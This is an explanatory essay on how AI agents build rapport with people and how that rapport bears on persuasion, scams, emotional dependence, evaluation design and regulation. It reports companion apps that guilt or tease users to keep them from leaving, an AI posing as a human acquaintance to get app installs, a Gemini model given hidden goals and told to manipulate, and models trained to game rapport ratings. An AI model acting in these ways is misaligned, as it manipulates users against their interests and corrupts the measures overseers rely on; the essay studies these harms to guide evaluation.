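How close people feel to a partner depends partly on what they think the partner is. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of this belief from the effect of the partner's words in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. Their two randomised studies involved 492 students at German universities. Each student typed answers to eight questions and, after each answer, read a partner's answer to the same question. Some had small talk, while others had "deep talk" about subjects such as their most treasured memory.

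The researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand, but pauses of a few seconds made the exchange look live. Six sets of answers came from real people and six from fictional students that PaLM 2, a Google language model, generated in February 2024. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, arranged by increasing overlap.

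In the first study, everyone believed their partner was human. After small talk, the human answers produced slightly more closeness (4.33 against 3.82), a difference that could be due to chance. After deep talk, the AI's answers produced more closeness. The second study used only deep talk and told some students that their partner was an AI. The table shows average closeness after deep talk, with the bottom row estimated from the paper's overall averages.

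| | AI's answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Partner labelled human | 4.48 | 3.85 |
| Partner labelled AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

The AI's lead seems to vanish once people know they are dealing with an AI, which is why the paper's title adds "but only when labelled as human". The evidence for "only" is thin, because a change this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time even if the label had no effect on the AI's lead. There is stronger evidence that the label itself reduced closeness. Telling people that their partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whoever had written the answers, but they still felt closer at the end of the conversation than at the start.

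Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to self-disclosure, which they measured by counting words about the self, emotions and other people. Such words made up 38% of the AI's answers and 32% of the human ones, and students felt closer to partners who used more of them (a correlation of 0.24). Students also disclosed slightly more to the AI. The AI's memories were invented, and it took none of the risk a person takes in describing a painful memory to a stranger. The study had only six partners of each kind, so the AI's answers could also have differed from the human ones in some other way that people liked.

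A test that hides the agent's nature measures the agent together with a false belief about it. The AI label caused a drop of 0.45 points, which is not much smaller than the AI's lead of 0.63 in deep talk, so a hidden agent could match human partners in a test but fall behind them in use. Students who thought they were writing to an AI also wrote shorter answers (182 words against 198), so the label changes how people behave as well as how they rate the partner. The 2007 experiment on well-timed nods has the same weakness, because speakers thought the movements came from a human listener. Evaluators who have a reason to hide the agent's nature should add a group that knows the truth.

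### How much rapport adds to persuasion

A series of large experiments on AI persuasion suggests that rapport is not the main factor in changing people's minds. If rapport made people much easier to persuade, social skill alone would make an agent dangerous. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold typed conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and champion debaters. In most conversations, the persuader argued for a British policy, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

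The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

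The AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it lost its lead over the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Groups that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A warm manner gave the human persuaders no visible advantage, since those who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

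Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

It is unclear how much of this applies to speech. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so a voice agent can't supply facts as fast as a chatbot, although it can talk much faster than a debater types. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two large studies that give little support to the idea that speech might compensate by building more rapport. One found that political messages had only a slightly larger effect in video than in text. The other found that attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

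Direct evidence on voice agents is scarce. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had 24 people discuss a debatable claim aloud with GPT-5 over four turns. Their beliefs moved towards the AI's position significantly more than those of a control group that talked about something else. But the study's totals imply a control group of only nine people. Participants could also read a transcript on screen, so some of the effect may have come from text. The study shows that a speaking agent can change minds, but not whether a voice makes an agent more or less persuasive.

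Rapport may have more influence in a group. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, put 480 people in typed conversations about healthy eating. In two of the four conditions, one agent argued for better habits while a second agent, Yuu, sided with the participant and raised doubts, then was persuaded halfway through. Participants' intentions shifted 0.43 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu had first had a friendly five-turn chat with them than when there had been no chat.

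The friendly chat contained no arguments for eating better, so its effect probably came from the relationship. The full arrangement still did not clearly outperform a single persuader without Yuu. When Yuu was friendly but stayed unconvinced, people changed less than they did with the single persuader. An agent that befriended Ruth and then appeared to be won over by Maya's argument might influence her in a way that no rapport questionnaire would detect.

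### Goodbyes, scams and dependence

Outside the laboratory, a company's income may depend on how long people keep talking, so what happens when someone tries to leave is revealing. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged the app's reply.

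Five of the six apps responded manipulatively to an average of 37% of goodbyes, from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer, while others hinted at something interesting to come. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, did this in none of its 200 conversations, so a companion app can evidently be warm without manipulating users into staying.

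The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell from the chatbot, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other manipulative replies also kept people longer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger prompted some of the responses to the other manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed.

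In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely. Some reassured the chatbot that it mattered. All of these messages would appear as engagement in a usage log. However, the researchers had told participants when to say goodbye, so they may have been in less of a hurry than people who needed to leave.

An agent can also resist goodbyes by accident. The museum robot Pepper kept asking Tom whether he had to leave, but only because it treated every sound as a turn to answer. An evaluator needs to know whether the behaviour is accidental or results from the agent's makers rewarding long conversations, because the two require different remedies even if their effect on the user may be much the same.

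Scammers build rapport only to exploit it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people texted two new acquaintances every day for a week. Both were supposedly human, but one was an AI agent. Participants trusted the agent more, and when each partner recommended an app on the last day, 46% installed it for the agent, compared with 18% for the human.

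Those percentages correspond to about ten people and about four. The two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university employees with six hours of training, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than professional criminals. The app was also harmless, and agreeing to try one is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Still, trust and compliance rose together here, and a high rapport score would have looked like a success.

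Dependence can develop without any plan to exploit the user. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT with text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. For the same amount of time spent with it, people who used either voice reported less emotional dependence than those who used text. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that people who were already quite dependent after the first week improved more with the expressive voice than with text.

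This doesn't mean that voice is safe. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, and those who spent longer were more dependent. If a voice increases dependence by encouraging people to talk longer, comparing people who spent equal time removes that part of its effect. But longer use may not cause dependence, because the study didn't assign people to long or short sessions, and lonely people may talk more. The study also used ChatGPT's older, turn-based voice system, so it can't show how people would respond to months with a full-duplex model.

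### Keeping the skill and changing the goal

These studies measure different harms, but few separate an agent's social skill from the purpose it serves. Akbulut and colleagues come closest. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. One group used a version of the model that had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky fund, and instructions not to deceive them. A second group used a version with the same kind of goal but instructions to use manipulative techniques. A third group read cards that argued for one side.

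The evaluation recorded people's beliefs and whether they signed a petition, asked to see an adviser, or gave up part of a bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement. In the policy conversations, 30% of the replies from the model told to manipulate contained a manipulative technique, compared with 9% from the other version. But in most comparisons, the model told to manipulate didn't change people's beliefs and behaviour more than the other version did. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change.

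An evaluator can't judge an agent's influence by counting manipulative phrases, or tell from changed minds alone whether the influence was fair. Results varied by subject and country. The AI had its strongest effects on investments and its weakest on supplements, so an agent that passed a test about politics might still fail one about money. The conversations were typed, and both versions of the model pushed an outcome the user hadn't chosen. A test of a voice agent would need another version whose goal was to serve the user.

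In the basic design, two groups talk to the same model, with the same voice, timing and memory. The model is instructed to help one group decide what suits them and to sell to the other. Random assignment makes this goal the only systematic difference between the groups. The evaluator should still check that both versions time their replies equally well and get similar rapport scores, because changing the instructions can also change the agent's manner.

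Adding plainer versions of both agents, which answer questions competently but don't respond to hesitation or mood, would show the effect of social skill. If the skilled seller outsells the plain one and its customers regret more of their purchases, the skill helps the seller and harms its customers. The skill benefits people if the skilled adviser leaves them more satisfied with their decisions than the plain adviser does.

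Four outcomes matter most:

- what people disclose, especially facts that the task doesn't require
- what they spend or agree to, compared with what they wanted beforehand
- how long it takes them to leave after they first say goodbye
- whether they stand by their choice after learning everything

A test of whether an agent lets people leave should include more than explicit goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues found explicit farewells in only 12% to 23% of conversations on three chat services. In the rest, people just stopped. In speech, people may also go quiet, say "anyway" or start talking to somebody else, and the agent should let them go.

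The choices also need room to vary. In the closeness studies, participants could send money to their partner in a game, but 47% sent the maximum, so Kleinert and colleagues dropped the amount sent as a measure. If nearly everyone sends the maximum to every partner, the amounts can't show which partner had more influence.

### Two agents with equal rapport

In this invented example, 400 people book a flight by voice, and the agent offers each of them travel insurance for €30. Half get an adviser, which tries to find out whether they need the insurance, and half get a seller, which tries to get them to buy it. After the booking, everyone rates their rapport with the agent. They then hear the full story, including the agent's goal, what it inferred from their pauses and whether their bank card already covers them. Those who bought the insurance can then cancel it for a full refund, and those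 who didn't can buy it at the same price.

| | Adviser | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 200 | 200 |
| Average rapport, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Bought the insurance | 60 | 110 |
| Bought it, then cancelled | 6 | 44 |
| Declined it, then bought it | 14 | 5 |

The two agents have the same rapport score, but 40% of the seller's buyers cancelled, compared with 10% of the adviser's. The seller sold 50 more policies than the adviser and still had 12 more after the cancellations. Its pressure helped some people who needed insurance and would otherwise have gone without it.

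The last row of the table matters as much as the one above it, because an agent that never recommended anything would have no cancellations but would leave some people without cover they wanted. Counting both kinds of mistake, 20 of the adviser's 200 travellers changed their decision (10%), compared with 49 of the seller's (about 25%). The gap of almost 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about seven points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

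Suppose a plain seller, which ignores hesitation, sold 75 policies to another 200 travellers and 15 of the buyers cancelled. The skilled seller's sensitivity to hesitation would then account for 35 extra sales and 29 extra cancellations. This would be much stronger evidence of manipulation than the sales figures alone, because people didn't want most of the extra policies once they understood them.

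Regret is an imperfect measure. People may cancel because they resent a sales pitch, even if the insurance suits them, or keep it because they don't like to admit a mistake. Learning the truth can also change how they remember the conversation. In the scam study, 20 of the 22 participants could pick out the AI once they knew that one partner was artificial, although almost none had concluded this during the week. Researchers could test for resentment by telling some of the seller's customers the facts about the insurance but withholding the agent's goal until they had decided. If these customers cancelled as often as those who knew the goal, resentment could not be the explanation. A second chance to cancel a month later would catch regrets that take time to form.

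### Rapport as a training target

Developers often train conversational models on people's ratings, so a model could easily learn to maximise a rapport score. The score would then lose much of its value as evidence, because training rewards whatever raises it, which could include inventing a childhood memory, agreeing too readily or making people feel guilty about giving a low mark. A model with these habits would score higher on the questionnaire even if its conversations got worse.

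*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* shows that early ratings can mislead even when people give them honestly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and participants had typed conversations with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

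In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to four points. Over the same month, people felt less understood and became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People were thus growing more attached to something they enjoyed less, and the conversations brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

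A developer who trained a model on ratings of first conversations would have seen only the 11-point lead. Moderately friendly versions were the most popular and produced the most attachment, so a developer can't avoid the problem by choosing the level of warmth that people like best.

A serious counterargument is that some work can't be done well without rapport. A pupil who feels foolish stops asking questions, and a patient who doesn't trust a nurse may leave out an important symptom. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that AI could support people who are waiting for therapy or have little access to it, with a human introducing the system and monitoring its use. A ban on building rapport would make agents worse at such jobs, and perhaps less safe.

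The reply justifies rapport as a means to an end, but it doesn't follow that developers should maximise it. In the four-week trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the colder ones. Warmth may matter more in lessons or treatment, which the trial did not involve, but its benefits there should appear in other results. Pupils should learn more and need less help over time, and patients should give fuller histories and follow their treatment. If a tutoring agent gets higher rapport scores while its pupils learn no more and find it harder to stop talking to it, the rapport is no longer helping them.

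A sensible target would therefore require enough rapport for the job and then reward the job's results. Developers should keep some measures out of training, such as users' ratings after a month, their regret after a full explanation and how long they take to leave. Developers could then use these measures to check whether a rise in the rapport score means anything. The measures stay useful only if developers don't keep adjusting the model until it passes them.

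### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, only where these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The seller in the invented example would probably fall below that threshold, because its customers lost €30 at most, while an agent that drew people into ruinous investments would probably meet it. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Agent Liability EU's *Future Proof The Authority Stack*.

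The same article bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as a person's voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. This could rule out a classroom tutor that listens for frustration in a pupil's voice, even if it is meant to help. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (Goodwin, 2026) explains that in other settings, organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. A museum whose robot read visitors' moods would have to inform anyone who joined a conversation with it, as well as the person who started it.

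Companies must also make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. An amending regulation postponed some of the Act's deadlines in July 2026, but COBALT's *digital omnibus on ai*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the transparency duties have applied since 2 August. The main delay to these duties concerned the marking of AI-generated content, and AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's regulator, notes that this delay did not extend to systems that interact directly with people. If an agent passed as human in a test, its rapport score therefore describes a situation that companies in the EU can't normally create for their customers. But the duty doesn't solve the problem of hidden goals, because Ruth could know that she was talking to a machine and still not know that it earned a commission.

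Some American states have laws specifically for AI companions. New York's has applied since 5 November 2025 and requires a reminder, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, that the companion is not human. California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders for users known to be minors. Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California exempts smart speakers that don't maintain a relationship from one conversation to the next and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response, so a speaker that remembers past conversations might not be exempt.

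In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that would require providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to exit and not to obstruct users who want to leave. The draft also called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. An evaluator could check compliance with the rule on leaving by using De Freitas and colleagues' method of saying goodbye and recording what the agent does next.
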